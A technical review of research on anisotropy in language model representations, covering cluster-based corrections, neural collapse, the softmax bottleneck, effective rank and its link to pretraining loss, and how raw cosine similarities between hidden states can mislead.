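### What the deleted directions contain

Many of the clusters consisted largely of punctuation or very common words such as "the". Rajaee and Pilehvar suspected that the vectors of these tokens record the structure of the sentence around them. For example, "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." have the same structure but little meaning in common.

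To test this, they used 200 groups of six sentences, where the sentences in each group had the same structure but unrelated meanings. For full stops, commas, "the" and "of", they counted how many of a token's nearest neighbours came from the same group. Deleting the widest directions reduced this number in all three models, so those directions carried information about sentence structure.

For verbs, the widest directions encoded tense. Rajaee and Pilehvar took verbs with several meanings from SemCor, a collection of about 37,000 sentences in which annotators marked the meaning of each word. They measured the average distance between two occurrences of the same verb. Each cell gives the distance before and after the correction.

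| Pair of occurrences | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tense, same meaning | 48.8 → 9.3 | 13.4 → 10.3 | 5.9 → 4.8 |
| Same tense, different meaning | 48.2 → 9.5 | 14.2 → 10.5 | 6.3 → 5.0 |
| Different tense, same meaning | 50.9 → 9.5 | 14.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 4.9 |

Before the correction, a change of tense moved a verb's embedding further than a change of meaning did in every model, but afterwards a change of meaning moved it slightly further. Both differences were small. In BERT, pairs that differed in tense were about 4% further apart than pairs that differed in meaning before the correction, and about 2% closer together after it, so most of the distance between two occurrences of a verb came from neither tense nor meaning.

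People who rate the similarity of two sentences mostly ignore tense and sentence structure, so removing this information from a model's representations improves STS scores. But the same information helps a model predict text. After "Yesterday she", for instance, a past-tense verb is much more likely than a present-tense one.

One experiment comes closer to testing whether the deleted directions are useful for other tasks. Rajaee and Pilehvar trained a small classifier on BERT's vectors without changing BERT itself. Averaged over six tasks, the score rose from 61.2 with the original vectors to 62.1 with the global correction and 63.2 with the cluster correction. Even the score on CoLA, which tests grammaticality, rose from 38.0 to 40.7, so the deleted directions cannot have held all the grammatical information that the classifier needed. Training also converged faster on the two tasks for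 which they show training progress. However, they applied the correction only after BERT had finished processing the text, so those directions were still available during BERT's own processing.

### The argument that clusters rule out isotropy

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh argue that isotropy is incompatible with clusters, and therefore with what linear classifiers need. A linear classifier gives each label a vector c and scores an example x by the dot product x·c, which equals

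½(‖x‖² + ‖c‖² − ‖x − c‖²).

For vectors of fixed length, the score is highest when x is as close as possible to c. They conclude that training should collapse all examples with the same label to one point.

Good clusters require short distances between examples with the same label and long distances between examples with different labels. According to Mickus and colleagues, isotropy requires long distances between all examples, so the two goals conflict whenever two examples share a label.

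To check the argument, they trained linear classifiers on four datasets and let training change the example vectors themselves:

- sentence vectors for 10,662 film review extracts, labelled positive or negative;
- sentence vectors for 9,842 sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither;
- word2vec vectors labelled by part of speech; and
- word2vec vectors labelled by broad categories of meaning, such as "animal" or "food".

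In all four, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell over 1,000 training steps. The correlations between the two scores were −0.81, −0.88, −0.95 and −0.98 respectively. Repeating this on eight GLUE tasks with three sentence encoders gave correlations between −0.84 and −0.94.

The size of these correlations is less informative than it looks. Each one compares two quantities over the steps of a single training run, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation. The main finding is the direction of the change, which was the same in every experiment.

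### A gap in the proof

The proof relies on the fact that IsoScore depends on the angle between the list of variances V₁, …, V_d and a list of d ones. The cosine of this angle is

(V₁ + … + V_d) / (√d × √(V₁² + … + V_d²)).

The numerator is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of examples. Mickus and colleagues treat that sum as the whole isotropy objective and leave out the denominator, which they acknowledge as a limitation. But the denominator changes along with the numerator. Doubling every coordinate quadruples the sum and leaves isotropy unchanged. Stretching the cloud along a single direction also increases the sum but can make the cloud less isotropic.

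Clusters and isotropy can coexist. Suppose four tight clusters of equal size sit at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variance is ½ along both axes and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the set is perfectly isotropic. The clusters are also separate, and a linear classifier with one label vector pointing at each cluster classifies every example correctly.

The same construction works in any number of dimensions, with one cluster on each side of the origin along every axis. In 768 dimensions, this gives 1,536 clusters, an IsoScore of 1 and a silhouette score that approaches 1 as the clusters get tighter. Clusters and isotropy can therefore coexist, contrary to the paper's general conclusion.

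### How isotropic a given number of clusters can be

The counterexample works only with many clusters. With only a few, clustering and isotropy do conflict, and a short calculation that goes beyond the paper by Mickus and colleagues shows exactly how much.

Suppose the vectors form K clusters so tight that each is almost a point. After centring the whole set, the K cluster means, weighted by cluster size, add up to zero. Any one of them therefore follows from the others, and together they span at most K − 1 directions. All the variance lies in those directions, so the participation ratio P is at most K − 1. Since IsoScore is (P − 1)/(d − 1),

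IsoScore ≤ (K − 2)/(d − 1), for K up to d + 1.

Clusters of equal size reach this limit if their means are all the same distance from one another. With more than d + 1 clusters, the limit is 1. The table gives the limit for vectors with 768 dimensions.

| Point-like clusters | Highest possible IsoScore |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 26 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.52 |
| 769 or more | 1 |

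Mickus and colleagues' experiments all fall near the top of this table. The film reviews have two labels, the sentence pairs have three, and every GLUE task they used has two or three. The word-category experiment uses vectors with 300 dimensions, and its number of trained parameters implies 26 labels. Words in that experiment can have more than one label, so there can be more than 26 clusters, but the classifier still uses only 26 directions to tell them apart. In all these cases, a classifier that collapses its examples must have a low IsoScore.

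The limit may also help explain why Rudman and Eickhoff's fine-tuned classifiers did better with lower isotropy, since most of their tasks had two or three labels. It does not explain their results on sentence similarity or on finding answers in a passage, because those tasks don't have a small set of labels.

Accurate classification does not require collapse, however. Suppose two equally common labels each form a round cloud of points in 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the centres are 6 units apart, a linear classifier is right 99.9% of the time and IsoScore is 0.91. Moving the centres 60 units apart lowers IsoScore to 0.003 but can raise accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

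In the first case, the silhouette score would be about 0.01 and would miss the two groups, because the labels are separated along only one direction while the vectors vary along 767 others. Mickus and colleagues are right that training tends to push labels further apart, since the usual loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident. But a linear classifier can still separate two labels almost without error when the vectors are isotropic.

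### Neural collapse

Research on image classifiers has examined where this kind of training ends. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse, which appears when training continues well after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four parts:

- the final vectors of all examples in a class collapse to the class mean;
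- the centred class means become equally long and equally far apart;
- each label's classifier vector lines up with its class mean; and
- the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

Equally spaced class means reach the limit (K − 2)/(d − 1), so complete neural collapse is as isotropic as K point-like clusters can be. Classifiers with few labels are anisotropic because few labels leave few directions available, and complete collapse uses those directions evenly.

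Next-token prediction is also classification, with one class for each token. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the number of classes does not prevent isotropy. But the usual conditions for neural collapse don't hold. The means of K classes in d dimensions can all be equally far apart only if K ≤ d + 1, and GPT-2 has far too many tokens for that. Some tokens are also far more common than others, the same context can have different continuations, and training usually ends long before the loss could approach zero.

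Wu and Papyan looked for partial collapse in 230 small language models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. They trained the models on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that uses about 29,000 different tokens. They grouped the final hidden states into classes according to which token came next. As models became wider and were trained for longer, the class means spread more evenly over the sphere and a measure of variation within classes fell. Both changes were correlated with better predictions on new text.

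The evidence for even spread is stronger than the evidence for tighter classes. To measure tightness, Wu and Papyan divided the variation within two classes by the fourth power of the distance between their means, where the standard measure uses the square. Doubling the length of every vector therefore cuts their measure to a quarter, even though the classes are no tighter relative to the distance between them. They also found that class means became longer in wider models and with more training, which would by itself lower the measure.

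Abrahao reports that the same choice produced a false trend in an earlier version of their own paper. With the standard measure, applied to ten groups of tokens, larger models did not consistently have tighter groups. Lower values mean tighter groups, and in Pythia the value was 4.6 for the 70-million-parameter model and 8.1 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

The measure of even spread doesn't have this problem, because it first scales every centred class mean to unit length. Wu and Papyan also compared 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data. Evenness of spread accounted for 49% of the differences in validation loss, and variation within classes accounted for 19%. The result for variation within classes could be chance, because it barely passes the usual threshold for significance and was one of seven properties tested.

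This counts against the idea that good prediction needs clustered class means. It does not show that the hidden states as a whole were isotropic, because each class mean is an average over many hidden states. The analysis also centres the means, so it cannot detect whether a mean offset helps or harms.

### Why the clusters in language models stay wide

Complete collapse would put all hidden states with the same next token at one point. Abrahao measured how far real models are from this by splitting the variance just before the last layer into three parts. In 13 of the 14 models, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance. Differences between tokens in the same broad category accounted for 4% to 13%, and differences between the ten categories for 4% to 12%. In the remaining model, GPT-2 XL, the categories accounted for 28%.

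These proportions hardly changed when the analysis covered about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500, and they showed no consistent trend with model size. Next-token clusters are therefore far from point-like, so the limit for point-like clusters does not explain why these models are anisotropic.

The clusters stay wide because the next token is only one of several that could have followed. "The capital of France is" and "Last summer they went to" can both precede "Paris", but the second also allows hundreds of other places. The model must assign different probabilities after the two phrases, so it cannot give them the same hidden state. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) finds that, in an idealised setting, the hidden states of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens collapse only within a certain subspace and can still differ outside it.

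Abrahao proves a minimum for this variation in the case of two tokens, a and b. Let q be the average probability of a when the choice is only between a and b, and let I be the average information, in natural units, that the context provides about the choice. Then

variance of (score of a − score of b) ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I.

If "he" and "she" are equally likely overall and the context almost always determines which one fits, I is close to its maximum of 0.69, and the variance of the difference between their scores must be at least about 2.8. That difference is the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, so the hidden states must vary along the direction from one unembedding vector to the other.

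The inequality is proved, and it held for all 286 token pairs that Abrahao measured. The typical variance was 21 times the minimum set by the bound, so the bound explains only a small part of the spread. But the variance closely followed the amount of information, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The model therefore uses at least some of the variation inside clusters to choose between tokens. Removing that variation may improve results on a similarity test, but it could also remove information the model needs for prediction.

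### Clusters of meaning

Isotropy can also conflict with another kind of cluster, in which vectors with related meanings lie close together. In complete neural collapse, every pair of classes is equally far apart, so "cat" would be as far from "dog" as from "truck".

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, watched small transformers pass from one arrangement to the other. In the simplest of three artificial languages, each example described one of four shapes in one of two colours, and the model had to choose among eight labels, such as "red circle". Each input had only one correct label, so the labels did not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue square.

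The models learned this structure anyway. After about 30 passes through the data, examples that shared a colour or shape had similar vectors. By 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened and the distances between the eight labels were more nearly equal. The largest models showed both stages most clearly. Results for the other two languages, which imitate simple grammar, were similar, although traces of the earlier structure remained at the end.

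The change makes the vectors more isotropic. In an ideal version of the early arrangement, colour takes up one direction with variance ½ and shape takes up three directions with variance ¼ each, so the participation ratio is 3.6. The ratio nearly doubles, to 7, when the eight labels are equally spaced, and the vectors no longer encode that some labels are more alike than others.

Real language models may never reach the second stage. Zhao and colleagues trained on the same examples thousands of times, while language models usually see most of their text once or a few times. Real contexts can also share possible next words, so training continues to favour placing those contexts close together. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that, in an idealised model, word and context vectors then reflect the main patterns of which words can follow which contexts, and that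 these patterns correspond to concepts. The patterns need not be equally strong, so a large vocabulary allows isotropy but doesn't make it likely.

Abrahao's measurements of models during training support this. In Pythia, the share of variance between broad token categories rose abruptly after 32 to 64 steps and peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps. By the middle of training it had fallen to 5% to 7%, roughly as expected from the artificial languages. But in four of the six model sizes it then grew again, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, while predictions kept improving. Another model family, OLMo-2, met three of the four criteria Abrahao had set in advance for a similar pattern, and its share was lowest after about the same number of training tokens.

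## Whether geometry predicts the performance of pretrained models

If anisotropy wastes capacity, as Gao and colleagues argued, anisotropic models should be worse than comparable isotropic ones at predicting the next token, the task they spend most of their training on. Several studies of pretraining have found a correlation between anisotropy and worse prediction, but this doesn't show that geometry affects prediction. A setting such as batch size could change both, or better prediction could change the geometry.

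### Small models that get worse late in training

Most of the evidence that anisotropy harms pretraining comes from the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. The smallest Pythia models improve for most of training and then get worse, a pattern researchers call saturation.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied this decline in *Why do small language models underperform?* In models with up to 410 million parameters, loss on a sample of their own training data rose late in training. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ, a science quiz, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last.

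The average cosine between last-layer hidden states jumped at about the same time, as did the largest singular value of the unembedding matrix relative to the others. Until then, the small models' singular values had been growing more equal.

Pythia-410M's loss also rose late in training, although only models with 160 million parameters or fewer developed high anisotropy in the last layer. Performance can therefore worsen late in training without it. Godey and colleagues call last-layer anisotropy a symptom of saturation and conclude that it is probably undesirable, but it could be a symptom without causing harm itself.

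### The softmax bottleneck

Godey and colleagues explain saturation by the softmax bottleneck, a limit on the predictions a model can make when its hidden states have few dimensions. If H contains one hidden state per context and W one unembedding vector per token, the table of all scores is HWᵀ. Each vector has d coordinates, so the rank of this table is at most d. Softmax turns the scores into log-probabilities by subtracting one number from each row, so the rank of the log-probabilities is at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, no choice of weights can match them exactly.

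With d = 1, for example, every vector is a single number. Suppose three tokens have the vectors −1, 0 and 1. A positive hidden state favours the third token and a negative one favours the first, so the second can never be the most likely.

Two coordinates remove that problem. If the token vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, pointing the hidden state at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability towards 1. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two coordinates are enough to give the most likely token the right probability, however large the vocabulary. But two tokens on opposite sides of the circle can't both be likely while all the others are unlikely. The bottleneck therefore restricts the other tokens' probabilities more than the top token's.

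To estimate how many dimensions language needs, Godey and colleagues recorded which tokens follow each four-token sequence in large text collections. They calculated how well a matrix of limited rank could approximate the resulting probabilities. A rank of 1,000 to 2,000 could halve the error, but the error became negligible only at ranks above 10,000 to 15,000.

They also froze several pretrained models and trained new unembedding matrices of limited rank on their hidden states. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size. Hidden states have 768 coordinates in Pythia-160M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, so this threshold falls between the models that developed last-layer anisotropy and those that did not.

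The experiment changed the rank directly, so it is good evidence that too few dimensions harm prediction, but it is not evidence that anisotropy does. A rank limit removes directions completely, while an anisotropic matrix can keep all of them and use some much more strongly than others. A small model also has the same rank limit from its first training step, so the limit alone cannot explain why the loss starts to rise so late.

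### Effective rank

Ordinary rank counts every direction that a matrix uses, however weakly. Effective rank also takes into account how evenly it uses them. If the singular values are σ₁, …, σ_d and p_k is the share of σ_k in their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

A matrix with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 4. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 2.6, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

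A mean offset in the unembedding matrix can by itself lower the effective rank without changing any prediction, because softmax cancels it. For example, the offset can enlarge one singular value from 1 to 7, which lowers the effective rank from 4 to 2.6.

### 108 small models

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether effective rank predicts performance in models they trained themselves, which follow the design of OLMo, an open model family. They trained 18 versions of each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting the token tables), varying the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of data. They report the effective rank of the unembedding matrix as a percentage of its maximum.

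Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But larger models tend to have both a higher effective rank and a lower loss. After controls for size and training settings, the correlation was only −0.13 in one of the paper's analyses and −0.26 in another. Models of the same size with nearly the same loss also differed widely in effective rank. It ranged from 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5.

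The table shows what happened when Kulkarni and colleagues changed the training settings.

| Change | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models; moderate decay helps larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot, in a direction that depends on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not at 0–1% | Rises | Rises |
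| More training data | Rises | Falls |

Batch size and weight decay affect both effective rank and loss, so rank and loss can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Ending training with a higher learning rate raised the effective rank but made predictions worse, so a higher rank does not guarantee a better model.

The result for more data is less clear because Kulkarni and colleagues increased the batch size from 32 to 512 along with the data, to keep the number of training steps manageable. Larger batches raise effective rank on their own.

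Effective rank could still matter despite the low correlation after controls. If batch size affected loss by changing the rank, holding batch size constant would hide that effect. Kulkarni and colleagues describe their results as observational because they could not easily control the geometry directly.

The relationship could also be stronger in larger models. After controls, the correlation was close to 0 for the two smallest model sizes and −0.48 for the largest. The paper marks −0.48 as statistically significant, but with 18 models and at least four control variables, a standard test would require a correlation of about 0.53 in either direction for significance.

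Mean offset may explain much of the gap between effective rank and performance. The last column of the table shows the effective rank that a perfectly round cloud of vectors would have if it were shifted far enough from the origin to match the average cosine that Kulkarni and colleagues report.

| Model | Average cosine | Effective rank | Effective rank with an offset only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-4M | 0.91 | 49% | 54% |
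| OLMo-28M | 0.79 | 74% | 79% |
| OLMo-75M | 0.66 | 85% | 88% |

An offset alone would produce at least three quarters of the shortfall from 100% in each of these models. This calculation is approximate, because real token vectors differ in length and don't form a perfectly round cloud. But if it is roughly right, most of the difference in effective rank between these models comes from the offset, which softmax ignores. Computing effective rank after centring the matrix would be a simple way to check.

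Other measures did no better. The partition score, which barely varied across these models, had a correlation of −0.28 with loss after controls. Neither the effective rank nor the average cosine of the hidden states correlated significantly with loss after controls. A model's loss on ordinary text predicted its loss on code much better than any measure of geometry did. No measure consistently predicted how well the models learned from fine-tuning on Python code and mathematical text, or how much of their original training they forgot.

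### Effective rank and saturation

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model to match Pythia-14M, differing in design only in that its attention and feed-forward layers ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply. The OLMo model had neither problem, so small size and very long training don't always lead to saturation.

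In a separate run with 8 billion tokens and small batches, the effective rank of OLMo-14M gradually fell to a low level, but its loss did not rise. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation, at least within 8 billion tokens. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the low-rank model might have got worse with more training.

Another problem in Pythia's training could have caused both the collapse and the rise in loss. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel layers, and note that the top singular value of the unembedding matrix was much larger in Pythia-14M than in their own models. They did not test either explanation separately.

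### When collapse does matter

The clearest exception in the study was quantisation, which saves memory by storing a trained model's weights with fewer bits. Highly collapsed models lost more performance when Kulkarni and colleagues quantised them. In the 4-million-parameter models, loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. The pattern was similar at 28 million parameters, with a few outliers, but inconsistent at 75 million.

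Some of the smallest models predicted text well despite an extremely low effective rank, but became much worse after quantisation. They were trained with weak weight decay, which could explain both the low rank and the sensitivity to rounding. Weak decay lets weights grow throughout the network, and a few very large weights make the rounding coarser for the rest. After controls, the correlation between effective rank and loss after quantisation was only −0.21. A low effective rank may still be a useful warning sign before quantisation, even if it doesn't cause the damage.

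### Limiting the rank during training

Godey and Artzi argue that the softmax bottleneck matters mainly because it slows learning. At each position, training produces an error signal with one number per token in the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix compresses this signal to d numbers before it reaches the rest of the network. In five model families, 95% to 99% of the signal's length lay in directions that the matrix discards.

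These percentages make the loss sound more complete than it is. The discarded and retained parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras, if the discarded part is 95% as long as the whole signal, the retained part is still 31% as long. The measure also doesn't depend on how evenly the matrix uses its directions. An isotropic matrix with the same directions would discard just as much, so this bottleneck is a separate problem from anisotropy.

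Godey and Artzi tested the effect of the unembedding matrix's rank by training eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same transformer layers, with 4,096 coordinates, but the rank ranged from 32 to 4,096. Each doubling of the rank lowered the loss. The model with the highest rank needed only 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with the lowest rank reached after 11 billion. This is strong evidence that the number of available directions affects how fast a model learns.

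In another experiment, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol, and found that a model with 576 coordinates failed to learn it when the vocabulary was large. This result is harder to interpret because the amount of training text stayed the same, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times with the largest. Having fewer examples of each symbol could also explain the failure.

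Godey and Artzi also tried pushing the unembedding matrix towards orthogonality, which makes its singular values more equal and so raises its effective rank. This slowed training. The experiment was preliminary and they give no figures, but it is a rare attempt to change effective rank directly during pretraining. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) instead adds a second path for predictions and gradients, which avoids much of the bottleneck.

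### Syntactic smoothing

In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues reduced anisotropy by changing the model's training targets. In ordinary training, the correct token has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0. Syntactic smoothing moves part of that probability to tokens that occur as the same parts of speech. If the correct token is a verb, for example, other verbs also get a share.

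This weakens the gradient that pushes rare tokens' vectors away from the hidden states. If an incorrect token has a target of t_i instead of 0, a gradient step moves its vector by η(t_i − p_i)h instead of −ηp_i h, so it moves towards the hidden state h whenever the model's probability p_i is below the target.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained a small eight-layer RoBERTa model on about 10 million tokens. They tested it on BLiMP, a set of paired similar sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured frequency bias as the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence contains the more common words, minus its accuracy when that sentence contains the rarer ones.

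The table compares ordinary training with uniform smoothing and three of the five syntactic versions. Uniform smoothing divides part of the target equally among all other tokens. MNLI tests natural language inference.

| Training | Frequency bias | Average cosine | BLiMP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 0.51 | 71.4 | 69.6 |
| Uniform, 20% | 5.5 | 0.40 | 73.2 | 70.1 |
| Uniform, 50% | 2.7 | 0.40 | 73.0 | 69.0 |
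| Syntactic, 20% | 2.9 | 0.40 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
| Syntactic, 50% | −0.2 | 0.34 | 72.1 | 67.2 |
| Syntactic, 80% falling to 0% | 5.2 | 0.31 | 72.2 | 67.7 |

Syntactic smoothing can almost eliminate frequency bias, and it makes the hidden states much less anisotropic. But its best BLiMP score is the same as that of uniform smoothing. Of the seven smoothed models, the three with the lowest average cosine also have the lowest MNLI scores. On the other three language tests, sentiment scores rise by up to 2.3 points, while grammaticality and question answering scores change slightly in both directions.

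Across checkpoints from the second half of training, frequency bias and anisotropy had a correlation of 0.73. Smoothing changes both, so the correlation does not show that either causes the other. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent observations. However, the experiment shows that a model can become much less anisotropic without a large gain or loss on these tests, which is consistent with the small effects of Coupled Adam and most fine-tuning penalties.

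### Larger models during pretraining

Studies of larger models mostly observe training without changing it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. Effective rank, computed from the variances of the final hidden states, fell quickly at the start of training, then rose two- to threefold, and later fell again.

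While effective rank was rising in the Pythia models, their predictions came to resemble the statistics of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came later, as effective rank fell and the hidden states became more anisotropic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rising anisotropy always makes a model worse. But knowledge tends to grow with more training anyway, so the timing does not show that anisotropy helped. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

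In their experiment with a small linear model, the late fall occurred only when some tokens were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Language models meet both conditions, which may therefore cause the fall in them too, but the experiment doesn't explain how the geometry affects performance.

Another of their tests suggests that the ten directions with the most variance matter less than their variance implies. Removing them changed SciQ accuracy by at most about one percentage point in six models. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to between 16% and 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The many weaker directions evidently hold most of what the models need for SciQ.

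Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable view of isotropy in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. They measured dispersion as 1 minus the average cosine. They grouped 100,000 passages by how well a model predicted them, and found that hidden states were more dispersed for passages the model predicted better. The pattern held across several model families and kinds of text.

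This compares different texts within one model, so it does not show that models with more dispersed hidden states predict better. The predictability of a text could also affect the geometry. When a model gives one token a high probability, its hidden state must favour that token, and the favoured token varies between passages. When no token is highly probable, the model may spread probability over common words in a similar way across passages, which would make the hidden states more alike.

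Li, Li and colleagues also report correlations above 0.90 between dispersion and performance across 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Both rise during training, so a high correlation is likely whether or not one affects the other.

Dispersion can rise while effective rank falls, because a smaller mean offset raises dispersion and more unequal variance across directions lowers effective rank. However, the two groups studied different versions of OLMo, so it is not certain that both changes happen in the same model.

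Model size may explain part of the link between dispersion and performance. Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-style models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward layers. In the wider models, average cosine similarity had less tendency to rise from layer to layer. They also found that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's predictions, did not reliably change this pattern, so a small model can learn from a larger one without acquiring its geometry.

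Li, Li and colleagues tested causation more directly by penalising average cosine similarity while training GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text. After 1,000 steps, the penalty lowered perplexity from 83.0 to 82.0 at the best learning rate and by about 3 points at the two others. When the training data also included Python code, they penalised only the similarity between Wikipedia and code vectors. This lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by 12 to 26 points, depending on the learning rate, but it was still at least 150. The models were at a very early stage of training, so the penalty may only have helped them learn faster at first.

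## Reading meaning from raw distances and angles

Researchers often compare two hidden states to judge whether a model treats two inputs alike, but how they interpret the result depends on their view of anisotropy. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.95. On Gao and colleagues' view, the model itself may be poor at distinguishing the inputs because its vectors are bunched together. Timkey and van Schijndel would suspect that the high cosine comes from a few large coordinates with little influence on the model's predictions, and would correct the vectors before comparing them. If anisotropy is a normal result of the transformer design, as Godey and colleagues argue, a cosine of 0.95 is informative only when compared with the cosines of other pairs. Rudman and Eickhoff's results suggest that correcting the vectors is risky, since it may shrink directions the model needs for its task.

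### What a cosine of 0.95 can mean

Suppose two unrelated sentences have the vectors

u = (4.36, 1, 0) and v = (4.36, 0, 1).

The first coordinate is the same for every sentence, and the other two represent what is specific to each one. The dot product is 4.36², or 19, and each vector has a squared length of 20, so the cosine is 19/20, or 0.95. Over a large and varied collection of sentences, the mean vector is (4.36, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, the vectors for two unrelated sentences would be only nearly orthogonal after centring.

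The offset squeezes the whole scale into a narrow band. If the individual parts have length 1 and a cosine of c after centring, the raw cosine is

(19 + c)/20 = 0.95 + 0.05c.

A close paraphrase with c = 0.9 therefore gets 0.995, and a sentence that points in the opposite direction gets 0.90. All three values look high, but their order is correct. In real data the individual parts differ in length, so centring can also change the order.

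Euclidean distance avoids this problem, and in the example it is 1.41 both before and after centring. But a direction with very high variance dominates Euclidean distance just as it dominates cosine.

*Lost in State Space* shows that the average cosine reveals little about how well cosines rank sentence pairs by similarity. On 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, averaged RoBERTa vectors had a mean cosine of 0.98, yet their cosines had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human ratings. Averaged Mamba-130M vectors had a mean cosine of 0.997 and a correlation of only 0.24. Another way of extracting vectors from Mamba gave a higher mean, 0.9999, and a better correlation, 0.32. Chance would almost never produce a correlation of 0.32 with 1,500 pairs, although the paper attributes Mamba's correlations to noise.

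### Why the model can ignore an offset

A later layer can learn to cancel an offset that misleads an observer. If the layer computes Wx + b and every input arrives with the same added vector c, then

W(x + c) + b = Wx + (b + Wc).

The extra term Wc is the same for every input, so the layer can remove it by learning a bias of b − Wc. Many recent models have no bias terms, but their layers can still learn weights at right angles to c, which makes Wc zero.

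Normalisation complicates this slightly, because the offset takes up most of u's length. Scaling u to length 1 therefore shrinks its second coordinate from 1 to 0.22. The next matrix can make up for that with weights 4.5 times larger, but cosine similarity has no learned weights, so larger coordinates influence it more. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model has learned to discount its offset.

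Inside an attention head, angles can be arbitrary. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a head uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Multiplying one query coordinate by 10 and dividing the matching key coordinate by 10 therefore leaves every attention score unchanged. But if two tokens have queries (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, the change turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Judging by cosine, the head would seem to treat the tokens differently before the change and alike after it, even though it computes the same function.

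Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a claim about a model's geometry should say which changes of coordinates would leave it true. Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect cosine similarity, but stretching some directions more than others does, and so does a shift unless the vectors are centred first. Their objection to angles between queries does not apply to the hidden states passed between layers, because rescaling queries and keys does not change those states.

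### How a few coordinates dominate cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate adds to cosine similarity. The cosine of u and v is a sum over coordinates, and coordinate i contributes

u_i v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖).

They averaged this over random token pairs and divided it by the average cosine to get the coordinate's share. To test whether the coordinates with the largest shares also determine which pairs score higher than others, they deleted those coordinates, recalculated every cosine, and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

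| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the largest coordinate | Variation explained without 1 coordinate | Without 3 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | 12% | 15% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | over 99% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 99% | 95% |

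In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate out of 768 almost entirely determines which pairs look similar. GPT-2's largest coordinate supplies three quarters of the average cosine, but deleting it leaves most of the variation between pairs in place, so it mainly raises all the cosines by a similar amount. Most of the variation disappears only after deleting the next two coordinates as well.

These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

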